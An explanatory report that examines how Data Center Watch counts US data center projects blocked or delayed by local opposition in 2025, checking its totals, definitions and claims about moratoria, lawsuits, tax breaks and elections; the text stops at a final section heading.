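# Data Center Watch's 2025 Updates on Local Opposition to US Data Centers

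## Who runs Data Center Watch, and what does it count?

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns against data centers in the United States and adds up the value of the projects those campaigns stop or slow. Its first report put the total at $64 billion. Two later updates covered the rest of 2025, and the first reported another $98 billion in about three months. Newspapers tend to quote these totals without the rules used to calculate them.

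A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. The sites technology companies want for AI can be enormous. The Stratos Project, planned for a rural valley in Utah, would have about 60 buildings on 40,000 acres and at its projected capacity would draw about 9 gigawatts, twice the electricity the state now uses, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. More ordinary proposals are still large for the places where they are proposed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, describes one in Wake County, North Carolina, with six buildings about 70 feet tall on roughly 190 acres.

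Developers often choose farmland or land near houses, where existing zoning does not allow industrial buildings. They then need the local government to rezone the land, which means changing its permitted use. They may also need a special permit, site plan approval, or a state regulator's consent to new power lines. Local authorities make most of these decisions, often after public hearings, so a few dozen determined residents can have considerable influence, and the White House has limited control even when it supports data centers.

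Residents' objections vary from place to place, but they often cite higher utility bills, water use, noise, lost green space and falling property values. They worry that utilities will build new infrastructure for a data center and spread the cost over all their customers. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one Wake County resident said. Supporters say data centers bring jobs and tax revenue.

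### 10a Labs and its project

10a Labs does most of its business outside Data Center Watch. The firm describes itself in a job advertisement, *Security Engineer*, as an applied research and AI security company that detects abuse of AI systems and does red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It lists its customers as "AI unicorns, Fortune 10 companies, and U.S. tech leaders" (a unicorn is a private start-up worth more than $1 billion).

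Data Center Watch was started because no single registry shows how many data center proposals are before local planning boards. Its founder, Robert McKenzie, told The Epoch Times that most coverage was local and anecdotal. (The interview is available in a ZeroHedge repost, *Data Center Construction Boom Faces Local Resistance In 28 State*.) Miquel Vila, the lead analyst, is the person who usually speaks publicly about its figures. Fortune (2026) describes him as a supply chain and political risk analyst at 10a Labs.

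### The first report

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* is the baseline for the later updates. It lists 16 projects and counts six of them, worth $18 billion, as blocked and ten, worth $46 billion, as delayed. The list is public, so readers can check the arithmetic and each project's classification.

| Place | Developer | Disclosed value | Status | Position as of March 2025 |
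|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | Tract | $14 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then announced a similar project nearby |
| Peculiar, Missouri | Diode Ventures | $1.5 billion | Blocked | City took data centers out of its zoning ordinance |
| Chesterton, Indiana | Provident | $1.3 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew |
| Richmond, Virginia | DC Blox | $500 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then proposed a smaller building on the same site |
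| Catlett Station, Virginia | Headwaters | $400 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon | Roundhouse | $100 million | Blocked | Port authority cancelled after voters recalled two officials |
| Prince William, Virginia | QTS and Compass | $24.7 billion | Delayed | Opponents were fighting the project in court |
| Culpeper County, Virginia | Culpeper Acquisitions | $12 billion | Delayed | Planning commission voted no; county board had not decided |
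| King George, Virginia | Amazon | $6 billion | Delayed | New county board had reopened the agreement |
| Midlothian, Virginia | Province Group | $3 billion | Delayed | County had approved; substation and power lines still to come |
| Fort Worth, Texas | WUSF 5 Rock Creek East | $750 million | Delayed | Council had approved zoning; site plan outstanding |
| Alexandria, Virginia | Starwood | $165 million | Delayed | State decision on power lines outstanding |
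| Santa Clara, California | GI Partners | $79 million | Delayed | City had approved, five months late |
| Warrenton, Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed | Court order had stalled work for at least a year |
| Burns Harbor, Indiana | Provident | Undisclosed | Delayed | Developer had withdrawn its petition in order to revise it |
| Manassas, Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed | County board had postponed its hearing twice |

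The dollar figures are disclosed values, meaning the planned investment publicly announced for each project. A developer may have spent very little of that money before opposition began. Three of the 16 projects have no figure, so the $64 billion total covers only 13 and is in that respect an undercount. Prince William, Tract and Culpeper together account for $50.7 billion, nearly four-fifths of the total, and nine of the 16 projects are in Virginia. The $79 million listed for Santa Clara is the price GI Partners paid for the property, not the planned investment. It barely affects the total, but it shows that a listed value can be whatever number was available. In Warrenton, the investment is listed as undisclosed, even though the price of Amazon's land was also known.

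The report is unclear about the period it covers. It gives its research timeline as May 2024 to March 2025, but it also refers to projects blocked or delayed over "the last two years" and includes the Cascade Locks cancellation from July 2023. A later summary, Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition*, refers to disruptions "tracked since 2023", and the site menu on Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* labels the first report "2023-Q1 2025". The staff probably began their research in May 2024 and included earlier events. A monthly rate calculated from the $64 billion figure could therefore be based on eleven months or about twenty-seven.

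Data Center Watch also counted opposition groups and found at least 142 in 24 states, including 42 in Virginia. It searched only the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had projects of more than 50 megawatts in planning or development. A group fighting a smaller developer's project in one of the other 22 states would not have been counted, so the results partly reflect where these four companies planned to build.

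Data Center Watch defines opposition broadly. It counts efforts to obstruct a data center or the infrastructure that would supply it with energy, such as transmission lines, as well as campaigns for restrictive zoning, closer oversight or special taxes. It also counts groups that oppose a new power plant if their success could indirectly hold back data centers in the area. Some of the 142 groups are therefore trying to regulate the industry rather than keep it out.

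The groups also differ a great deal in strength. Data Center Watch separates grassroots groups, which have no legal structure and usually form around one proposal, from formal organizations such as local chapters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Grassroots groups write letters and speak at meetings, while formal organizations often have paid staff and can afford to sue. The headline count includes both kinds and counts each group once, whether it is a Facebook group or a Sierra Club chapter.

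### What makes a project blocked or delayed

The staff used public material (local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements) to build a database of activists, officials and projects. They update it continuously and caution that some figures are estimates that may change.

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked when it has been "definitively halted", either because local authorities denied a permit or because the developer withdrew the proposal in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed when something has disrupted the original timeline but the developer is "still working to get permitting and regulatory approval". Extended reviews, temporary denials, lawsuits and opposition strong enough to make a developer change or postpone its plans can all qualify a project as delayed.

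Data Center Watch reclassifies a blocked project as delayed if the developer revives it. If the developer instead withdraws and then submits a similar proposal at a different site nearby, Data Center Watch counts the new proposal as a separate project and keeps the old one listed as blocked.

Tract's Arizona plan shows how much the second rule can affect the totals. Tract, a developer, needed a rezoning to build a $14 billion data center complex in Goodyear and Buckeye. Residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources, and pressed the authorities to refuse. Tract withdrew in May 2024. In August it announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, near the airport, with the mayor's support. Under the rules, the first project is blocked and the second is new, so the full $14 billion still counts as blocked.

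Counting Tract's first project as blocked is defensible, because residents did win at that site, but it is a poor guide to how much construction the opposition prevented. The project's $14 billion is almost four-fifths of the blocked total. If the August announcement is treated as the same investment moved to a nearby site, that total falls from about $18 billion to less than $4 billion. The combined total of $64 billion would not change, since the project would only move from blocked to delayed. If the second site also met opposition, the rules would allow its value to be counted separately.

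The staff do not seem to have applied the first rule consistently. DC Blox withdrew its Richmond proposal in November 2024 and three months later announced a smaller building on a part of the same site that needs no rezoning. A project revived on the same site should count as delayed, but this one is still listed as blocked. Perhaps the staff thought the new 65,000-square-foot building was too different from the original plan for up to 195,000 square feet, though the written rules have no test for size. By contrast, they list Provident's Burns Harbor project as delayed, even though Provident withdrew its petition, said it would modify the plan and had submitted nothing new by March 2025.

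Projects listed as "delayed" faced very different degrees of trouble. The Prince William project, the largest on the list, faced at least three lawsuits and an uncertain future. Santa Clara's council had approved the GI Partners building in August 2024, and by March 2025 the project was moving ahead, five months behind schedule. Data Center Watch counts each project in the total at its full value, regardless of how long the delay lasted or how likely the project was to survive it, which is a good reason to read the $18 billion and the $46 billion separately.

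A developer's withdrawal counts as blocked only if it came in response to local opposition, so someone has to judge why the developer withdrew. The reason is rarely clear. Four of the six blocked projects are withdrawals, and they account for about nine-tenths of the blocked value. Rogelberg reports that the developer in Wake County withdrew its applications after petitions and protests, but cited zoning changes that had delayed construction.

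Data Center Watch concedes near the top of its first report that attributing delays exclusively to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape". Regulatory compliance, infrastructure readiness, utility availability, economic incentives and the wider market also play a part, it says, and each project needs its own assessment. This warning has been repeated less widely than the number. Even the project's own free summary of the second half of 2025, *Data center opposition has consolidated*, says without qualification that local opposition "blocked or delayed" dozens of projects.

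### Independence and access

It is less clear who the work is for than how it is done. An earlier version of Data Center Watch's homepage called the project both "a boutique research firm" and "a consulting firm", and said its team monitored activists, elected officials and online campaigns so that clients could "identify and evaluate political risks" to their big developments. Journalists have since described the parent company, 10a Labs, differently. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) called it an "AI security consultancy", while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it a "nonpartisan research firm". The second description does not indicate that the firm's customers include big technology companies.

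Jackson and Totoni (2026), in *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*, are more suspicious. They quote a job posting in which Data Center Watch seeks people to research "political risks emerging from local opposition to data centers", partly through social media, which they read as the language of intelligence gathering. A representative told them that the project has no hiring department separate from that of 10a Labs. This shows that the project and the company are close, but not that any customer has influenced a count. Data Center Watch's first report names no client or sponsor, and it states that it does not judge the merits of the activists' concerns.

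A business that sells information about political risk has an incentive to make that risk look large. Several of the choices described above make the totals larger or more dramatic, such as counting a project's full value for a short delay or counting a relocated project as blocked. These choices may be innocent, and the undisclosed values have the opposite effect. Outsiders can at least see the choices in the first report, because its PDF edition links entries to local news stories and government documents. The entry on the Tract withdrawal, for instance, links to an article in the Arizona press.

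Data Center Watch charges for most of its later work. Its *Q2 2025 Update* went on sale at $2,500. For the second half of 2025, it sells an eight-slide presentation and a 36-page analysis with full project-level data, and it gives the price of the analysis only on request. The only free material is a page of key takeaways for each update, plus whatever subscribers and reporters pass on. Those pages do not repeat the definitions of blocked and delayed or list the projects behind the totals, so an outsider cannot check the $98 billion in the way that turned up Santa Clara's land price and DC Blox's second plan.

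## How much did the 2025 updates say was blocked or delayed?

Data Center Watch put the value of blocked and delayed projects at $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 and at $152 billion or $156 billion for the whole year. Its free pages give no separate total for the other nine months, but subtracting the second-quarter figure leaves $54 billion or $58 billion, much less than in the second quarter alone.

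### The second quarter

Data Center Watch counted 20 blocked or delayed projects with $98 billion in potential investment in its second-quarter update, which covers late March to June 2025. That was more than everything it had previously tracked since 2023. It announced the update in mid-November in *Briefing 11/14/2025* (2025), an issue of its weekly newsletter.

News outlets quickly picked up the number and kept using it. S&P Global, a financial and energy data company, rounded it to $100 billion. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press story from January, still treated April to June as the latest reporting period because Data Center Watch had released nothing newer.

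Levy also reports that the 20 projects were in 11 states, and attributes their trouble to "state-level pushback" as well as local opposition. Data Center Watch links the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota partly to lawmakers reconsidering tax abatements, the tax reductions that states and towns offer to attract developers. A developer who loses a tax break may stop work even without organized local opposition. If those suspensions are among the 20, the $98 billion includes some investment that stalled over subsidies and not only over local planning fights.

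The first report separated blocked projects from delayed ones, but the free page does not divide the $98 billion this way. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of it developers had abandoned and how much was only delayed.

### Two-thirds of what?

The update also prominently reports that 66% of "tracked protested projects" were blocked or delayed. Opposition groups were targeting 30 projects during the quarter, so the percentage almost certainly comes from dividing the 20 blocked or delayed projects by 30.

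The two-thirds rate applies only to protested projects, a qualifier that tends to be dropped. Levy gives it as two-thirds of the projects Data Center Watch "was tracking", which a reader could easily take to mean two-thirds of all proposals. But a data center that won its permits without attracting an opposition group would not be among the 30, and the projects that were counted were probably the more contentious ones to begin with.

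The rate also does not show how much difference the protests made, because data centers run late for other reasons too. Measuring the effect of opposition would require knowing how many comparable projects without protests were delayed over the same three months, which Data Center Watch does not publish. The sample is small enough that two projects more or fewer would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

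Some developers win these fights quickly, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 04/10/2026* (2026) notes that "opposition does not always lead to delays." Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. In Imperial County, California, opponents of a large campus gathered more than 3,400 signatures, launched a ballot initiative to ban data centers and tried to recall the chair of the county board, but the board approved the campus in April 2026.

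### The "125% surge"

The second-quarter update is headlined "125% Surge in Data Center Opposition", but the free page does not repeat the figure or explain what rose by 125%.

None of the published totals fits a 125% increase. The value of affected projects rose 53%, from $64 billion in the first report to $98 billion, and the number of known opposition groups rose by about a third. A 125% increase would make the new figure two and a quarter times the old one, so the first report would have to show about nine projects or about $44 billion, and it shows neither.

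The "125% surge" may come from dividing the 20 projects counted in the update by the 16 listed in the first report, which gives 125%. If so, the headline is wrong, because going from 16 to 20 is an increase of 25%. But this is only a guess, and the percentage may instead come from a measure in the paid edition, such as petition signatures. The figure is not reliable enough to quote until Data Center Watch explains it.

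A 25% increase would, oddly, understate the change, because the two counts cover very different lengths of time.

### The monthly comparison

The $98 billion for the second quarter averages about $33 billion a month. The first report's monthly average depends on when its period began, which Data Center Watch left unclear. If the $64 billion covers the eleven months of research from May 2024 to March 2025, the average is about $6 billion, and the second-quarter average is between five and six times as high. If it covers everything from January 2023, the average is about $2.4 billion, and the second-quarter average is nearly 14 times as high.

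An interview published in April 2026 helps to choose between them. Egan (2026), in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States*, an article for an industrial news service, quotes Miquel Vila's annual counts of delayed or cancelled projects: one in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The counts for 2023 and 2024 add up to 16, the number of projects on the first report's list. They are very probably the same projects, and the one from 2023 is presumably the Cascade Locks proposal.

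On that reading, almost all of the $64 billion belongs to 2024, at a rate of about $5.3 billion a month. The lower figure of $2.4 billion comes from including 2023 in the average, though that year contributed only one small project. There may have been few fights in 2023, or the staff may have missed some because they did not begin their research until May 2024. Either way, a multiple of about six is much easier to defend than one of 14.

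Most of that jump seems to have come from the number of projects. Data Center Watch found 20 in one quarter, against 15 in the whole of 2024, while their average value was about the same as before. It was $4.9 billion in the second quarter, and also $4.9 billion among the 13 projects in the first report that had a disclosed value. (If some of the 20 had no disclosed value, the second-quarter average for the rest would be higher.)

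Still, three months is a short time to measure something this uneven. A single project the size of the one in Prince William, at $24.7 billion, would account for about 25% of the $98 billion, and a few large projects may have made up as much of the second-quarter total as they did of the total in the first report.

### The second-half update

Data Center Watch's free page for its update on the second half of 2025 gives no release date. The newsletter of April 10, 2026 still described the report as forthcoming, so it came out later. Egan's article had already published its main figures on April 8, giving a count of 48 projects and a value of at least $156 billion. Fortune repeated them in May.

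The free page covers six months but has no total for them. It has two different totals for the full year. In its first key takeaway, Data Center Watch writes that local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of projects representing $152 billion. In the short summary lower down, the figure is "at least $156 billion" for projects with publicly disclosed values that met "coordinated local opposition, moratoria, and litigation".

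The second description is slightly broader, so the extra $4 billion might be for projects that faced a moratorium or a lawsuit but not a local campaign. Or someone may have updated one number and forgotten the other. Vila used $156 billion in public, which suggests that it is the current figure. The gap is under 3% and only slightly more than the value of an average project that year, so it makes little difference to what follows.

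Vila told Egan that developers or authorities had cancelled 31 of the 48 projects and that the other 17 were delayed. In the first report, six of the 16 projects were blocked. If "cancelled" here means the same as "blocked", the share of projects that opponents stopped outright, at least for a time, rose from 38% to 65%. These counts have no dollar breakdown, and the share of projects blocked can differ a lot from the share of value blocked. In the first report, the six blocked projects made up 38% of the list but 28% of the value.

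### What is left for the rest of 2025

Subtracting the second quarter from the full-year figures leaves 28 projects worth $54 billion to $58 billion for the first, third and fourth quarters combined.

| Period | Months | Projects | Disclosed value | Value per month | Projects per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, from May 2024 | 11 | 16 | $64 billion | $5.8 billion | 1.5 |
| First report, from January 2023 | 27 | 16 | $64 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.6 |
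| Second quarter of 2025 | 3 | 20 | $98 billion | $32.7 billion | 6.7 |
| Rest of 2025 | 9 | 28 | $54–58 billion | $6.0–6.4 billion | 3.1 |
| All of 2025 | 12 | 48 | $152–156 billion | $12.7–13.0 billion | 4.0 |

The second quarter accounts for more than three-fifths of the dollar value blocked or delayed in 2025 but only about two-fifths of the projects. Projects in the other three quarters were smaller, averaging about $2 billion each. The monthly dollar value in those quarters was similar to that in the period covered by the first report, but the number of projects per month was about twice as high.

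These averages may understate activity in the second half of the year because they include the first quarter. The first report's research ran to March 2025, yet Vila's annual counts seem to place all of its projects in 2023 and 2024, so perhaps very few projects were blocked or delayed between January and March. If all 28 remaining projects date from the second half, the rate for that period was $9 billion to $10 billion a month, nearly double the 2024 rate but less than a third of the second-quarter rate.

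Either way, the dollar total for 2025 peaked in the second quarter, since the other three quarters together come to less than $98 billion. Data Center Watch counted more, about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The number of projects probably also peaked in the second quarter of 2025, but one of the other quarters could have had 21 or more if the remaining two had seven or fewer between them.

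The subtraction assumes that Data Center Watch did not revise its second-quarter figures before adding up the year. It may well have, since it treats some of its figures as provisional. It might have found a better value for a large project, or dropped one that had stalled for another reason. But only a large revision would change which quarter was highest. Even if the rest of the $156 billion fell in a single quarter, the second-quarter total would have to drop below $78 billion, a cut of a fifth, for the other quarter to exceed it.

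It also assumes that each project appears once in the annual total, in the period when it first ran into trouble. A project delayed in May and blocked in November would then count toward the second quarter, not the second half. The remainder of $54 billion to $58 billion therefore measures newly affected projects. It leaves out older fights that were still going on, and there may have been many of them, since lawsuits and extended reviews can easily last longer than three months.

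Undisclosed project values also complicate the dollar totals. In October 2025 developers pulled a project in Matthews, North Carolina, from the council's agenda after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a campus several times the size of the Mall of America was on hold over its environmental review, and the developer had not named the company that would use it. Levy describes both projects but gives no investment figure for either. Projects like these can raise the count without adding to the dollar total, which might partly explain why the second half looks so much smaller in value than in number.

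A single large project could also affect the totals substantially. The Data Center Watch newsletter from November 2025 describes a proposed $12 billion campus in Kansas City, Kansas, that was on hold because of a protest petition and a lawsuit over its rezoning. If the annual total includes that campus and counts it in the second half of the year, the campus accounts for more than a fifth of the dollar value blocked or delayed outside the second quarter.

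Data Center Watch nevertheless called both periods a turning point. In the first update, it wrote that the second quarter "marked a turning point in data center development risk" and that opposition was accelerating "in both scale and frequency". In the next, it used the phrase "turning point" for the third and fourth quarters because opposition had become a "national-level narrative". The dollar totals support the first claim, at least for that quarter, but not the second, since the value of newly affected projects fell sharply after June. A turning point in the second half would have to be shown by other evidence, such as the spread of opposition groups and their influence on laws and elections.

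## Where did opposition spread in 2025, and how did its tactics change?

The dollar value of newly affected projects fell after June 2025, but the number of known opposition groups more than doubled. Data Center Watch had found 142 groups by March 2025 and 188 by the end of June. By December the total was 396, according to its later update. The net gain was about 15 groups a month in the second quarter and about 35 a month in the second half.

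| Position at | Groups | States | Petition signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 142 | 24, from a search of 28 | More than 31,000 since 2022 |
| June 2025 | 188 | 17 with active campaigns that quarter | No published total |
| December 2025 | 396 | 42 | Slightly more than 235,000 from July to December |

The second-quarter update's count of 17 states does not show a retreat from the earlier 24, because it includes only states where groups were campaigning between late March and June. The earlier count included every state where Data Center Watch had found a group by March. Data Center Watch counted 53 active groups in the second quarter, fewer than a third of the 188 it knew about. Some of the others had presumably already won or lost their fights.

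Data Center Watch later called all 396 groups "active" too. If the word meant the same thing both times, the number of active groups rose from 53 to 396 in six months. More likely, 396 is a running total, following the earlier totals of 142 and 188, and includes some groups that were no longer active.

The rise from 24 states to 42 must partly reflect a wider search. The first report covered only 28 states, so at least 14 of the 18 additional states were outside its search area. Data Center Watch may have dropped the old limit, or it may have kept its rule of searching wherever the four largest companies planned big projects and added states as those companies expanded. It does not say which in its free summary, and it gives no separate count for the original 28 states. The number of groups probably did grow, since a doubling in six months is a lot to attribute to better searching, but the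 number of states is weak evidence of geographic spread.

Petition signatures rose even faster. Data Center Watch's first report found just over 23 petitions with more than 31,000 signatures since 2022. The group later counted over 235,000 signatures in the first quarter of 2026 and described that as "nearly matching" the previous six months, which suggests the total for the second half of 2025 was slightly higher.

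Fast Company's *As data center backlash grows across the country, Change.org sees a surge* (2025) reports a much lower signature count for the same year. Change.org had at least 113 petitions mentioning data centers in 2025, with about 50,000 signatures in total. Most of the signatures in Data Center Watch's total must therefore come from other sites or from a broader definition. A few large petitions can also change the total substantially. One against turning an abandoned mall in Prince George's County, Maryland, into a data center drew more than 20,000 signatures by September.

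Groups also learned from one another. In OPB's *Virginia is for … data centers?* (2025), an organizer in Virginia, where the industry and its opponents have the longest history, said she had taken calls from Oregon, Missouri, Indiana, Maryland and Georgia. In Chesapeake, Virginia, residents met in a church hall within days of a proposal becoming public, and a Sierra Club representative attended. This looks more like imitation than central direction, although more than 230 health and environmental groups signed a letter to Congress in December calling for a national moratorium.

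### Pausing projects and rewriting local rules

Data Center Watch says that opposition in 2025 "extended beyond local campaigns into litigation, moratoria" and challenges to by-right development, which is construction that existing zoning already allows. By-right projects matter to opponents because they need no rezoning vote, where residents usually have the most influence. DC Blox's second plan near Richmond avoided a rezoning this way.

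Some of these tactics were already in use before 2025. Opponents had sued over the Prince William project, and Peculiar, Missouri, had removed data centers from its zoning ordinance in 2024. But in 2025, opponents seem to have tried more often to change the rules for a whole county or state, instead of fighting one site at a time.

A moratorium stops permits or construction for every developer while officials write new rules. In May 2025 the commissioners of Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, unanimously paused new data center projects for 180 days. They were responding to a wave of proposals that included Project Sail, a $17 billion campus. According to Georgia CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025), the county was the second government in metro Atlanta to do this, after Douglas County adopted a 90-day pause in March.

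Residents used the time to press for a stricter ordinance. Their requests included limits on building in rural areas, protection for Muscogee historical sites and financial guarantees to cover decommissioning costs, according to DeSmog's *Georgia County Puts Off Key Data Center Vote After Public Backlash* (2025). The moratorium expired in November, and the county replaced it with a permanent ordinance. In April 2026 the commissioners voted 3–2 to rezone 829 acres for Project Sail, with 17 conditions, according to the online tracker *Georgia Moratoria*.

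After that vote, opponents collected more than 11,000 signatures, enough to force a referendum. *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the county will vote on January 12, 2027, twenty months after the original pause. Voters will decide whether to repeal the rezoning and ban all data centers and crypto mining facilities from the county. The commissioners expect legal challenges.

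By 2026 some governments were adopting moratoria before any developer had applied. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, cites Independence County, Arkansas, which halted data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, probably the same campus that was on hold in late 2025.

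Some residents proposed their own zoning rules. In Archbald, Pennsylvania, the borough council was considering a zoning overlay that would allow data centers in certain areas, and opponents urged it to adopt their stricter amendment instead, according to Data Center Watch's November 2025 newsletter. According to the same issue, homeowners in two Wisconsin communities formed a coalition against the power lines for a data center in a third community.

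### Tax breaks

Data center developer Applied Digital paused a $16 billion AI campus in South Dakota after state lawmakers rejected a bill to give developers sales tax refunds. Calma (2025), in *Communities are rising up against data centers — and winning*, treats this as part of a wider turn against "sweetheart deals" in both Republican and Democratic states.

Neither Calma nor Data Center Watch's free summary links the pause to a residents' campaign against that site, so the pause is better evidence of political risk than of local opposition.

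Calma also reports $24.2 billion blocked and $73.7 billion delayed in the second quarter, a breakdown missing from the free page. If the delayed total includes Applied Digital's campus, that campus accounts for more than a fifth of it. Data Center Watch also mentions a suspended project in Minnesota but does not name it. It is not the Hermantown campus, whose problems began later in the year.

### Winning the vote, or preventing it

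Most local campaigns still focused on rezoning hearings. Residents organized on Facebook, filled the room and made it politically risky for officials to vote yes. In September 2025, Google withdrew a proposed data center in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, after residents objected to its water and electricity use. Google made the request minutes before an expected rejection, according to *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*, an article from the energy and climate news site Heatmap. The local school district had supported the project because it wanted the tax revenue.

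Google's withdrawal came too late for the second-quarter update, but it fits the definition of a blocked project and would belong in the figures for the second half. Bryce Gustafson of the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana advocacy group, told Levy that more than a dozen projects in the state had lost rezoning petitions. The coalition was also tracking more than 40 proposals there that September, so the losses were a substantial share of the activity, though both counts come from an opponent of the projects.

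Maxx Kossof, an executive at a Chicago development firm, told Levy that developers worried about zoning were considering selling their sites as soon as they had secured a power supply. The power supply makes the land more valuable, and selling leaves the buyer to deal with opposition from neighbors.

### Going to court

Opponents can still sue to stop a project after a local government approves it. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia was to have up to 37 data centers on about 2,000 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. After the county approved the rezoning, residents and the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, sued.

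A county judge dismissed one suit by opponents in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. But a court later invalidated the zoning changes, and the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in March 2026. Both developers, QTS and Compass, have since given up on the project, according to Juriga and Ray (2026) in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition*. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending it.

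Data Center Watch's first report listed the Gateway as delayed, at $24.7 billion. After this outcome, counting it as blocked would raise that report's blocked total from $18 billion to about $43 billion. Data Center Watch publishes its quarterly totals before anyone knows whether a delay will end in approval, as in Santa Clara, or in the loss of the whole project.

Opponents can also combine procedural rules with a lawsuit. In Kansas City, Kansas, nearby landowners filed protest petitions against the rezoning for the $12 billion Red Wolf campus, so the rezoning needed a supermajority to pass. The vote on the northern part of the site fell short. The southern part advanced only after eight people withdrew their signatures. Plaintiffs suing over the southern part allege that the developer and a law firm helped arrange those withdrawals, and in October 2025 a judge allowed their case to proceed.

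### State law and elections

Data Center Watch writes that the backlash "hardened into law, elections, and policy" during 2025. In state policy, this is true mainly of rules about who pays the costs associated with data centers. Virginia's utility regulator created a new rate class for large electricity users in November, and Oregon passed a law requiring something similar, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). Legislators in Virginia, Maryland and Minnesota introduced bills to limit tax incentives or protect other customers from higher energy costs.

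Statewide bans on construction came later and have been harder to pass. New York became the first state with a moratorium in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exception for a data center project in Jay that residents strongly supported.

The claims about elections are harder to test. Data Center Watch says that data centers influenced the 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. Fortune (2025) says that opposition to them "helped tip elections in Democrats' favor" in Virginia and Georgia. Calma attributes the Democrats' wins in the New Jersey and Virginia governor's races partly to rising electricity costs. Voters may blame data centers for their bills, but those who voted over bills were not necessarily voting against data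 centers. Virginia's new governor, Abigail Spanberger, had campaigned on stopping data centers from raising everyone else's energy costs, which is compatible with building more of them.

Local elections offer clearer examples. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported Amazon's data center, leaving a council made up entirely of opponents. The candidates had disagreed about a particular project, and the result affected its chances.

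Data Center Watch has since become more cautious. In its September 2026 briefing, it wrote that there is "limited evidence" that positions on data centers consistently determine election outcomes. This does not quite contradict the earlier claim, because an issue can influence some elections without deciding most of them. Still, it means the 2025 results are not proof that opposing data centers wins votes.

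In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably did not flip many votes.

Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think about data centers, because voters decide on that issue alone. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) counts 41 local measures and reports that voters favored restrictions or bans in all but one. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized.

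### Did opposition cross party lines?

Evidence from 2025 suggests that opposition came from both parties. For its first report, Data Center Watch reviewed public statements by elected officials in districts where developers were considering large projects. Of the officials who had opposed the projects, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. This does not show that Republicans were more likely to object, since large projects tend to be in Republican-leaning states, where more officials are Republicans.

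In opposing data centers, Republicans more often criticized tax breaks and strain on the power grid, while Democrats emphasized the environment and resource use. The difference seems smaller among voters. In Heatmap polling, registered Democrats and Republicans agreed at similar rates with complaints about water and electricity use.

The parties have since diverged over how far to restrict data centers. Data Center Watch (2026) found in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* that 78% of the candidates elected to Congress favored some regulation or restriction, but 23% of the Democrats supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 3% of the Republicans. Among newly elected governors, 50% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans did. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, is typical of the more moderate position. In May 2026 he signed a law meant to make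 data centers pay for their own utility infrastructure, but he did not pause construction.

### The industry's reply

Dan Diorio, vice president for state policy at the Data Center Coalition, told S&P Global, "We support paying our full cost of service for electricity." The coalition is a trade association that represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others. Diorio also said that other customers should not have to cover stranded costs, meaning money a utility spends on equipment that then goes unused. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, is not satisfied by such promises because, she argues, paying an electricity bill is different from covering all the grid upgrades a data center requires.

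The industry has a reasonable case on past electricity bills. Juriga and Ray compared prices in states with and without data centers of at least 100 megawatts and found no sign that households systematically paid more in states that had them. They attribute most of the recent rise in residential rates to general inflation. State averages could hide local increases, though, and future bills may differ. In July 2026, PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 states, spent $16.4 billion in an auction for future generating capacity. Its independent monitor estimated that $6.3 billion of this was for power that data centers needed.

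The coalition also argues that data centers bring well-paid jobs and property tax revenue, but this has not always persuaded residents. The project that developers pulled in Matthews, North Carolina, would have funded half the city's budget, yet the mayor told Levy that messages from the public ran "999 to one against".

Some in the industry blame this resistance on false claims about pollution. Diorio has focused more on trust, telling The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the industry "needs to do more" to develop it, Hansen reports. Secrecy has been part of the problem. In Hermantown, internal emails showed that state, county, city and utility officials had known about the campus for a year before the public did. The city released the emails only after an environmental group filed a records request, days before a vote on the rezoning.

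## Do the figures show that opposition was accelerating?

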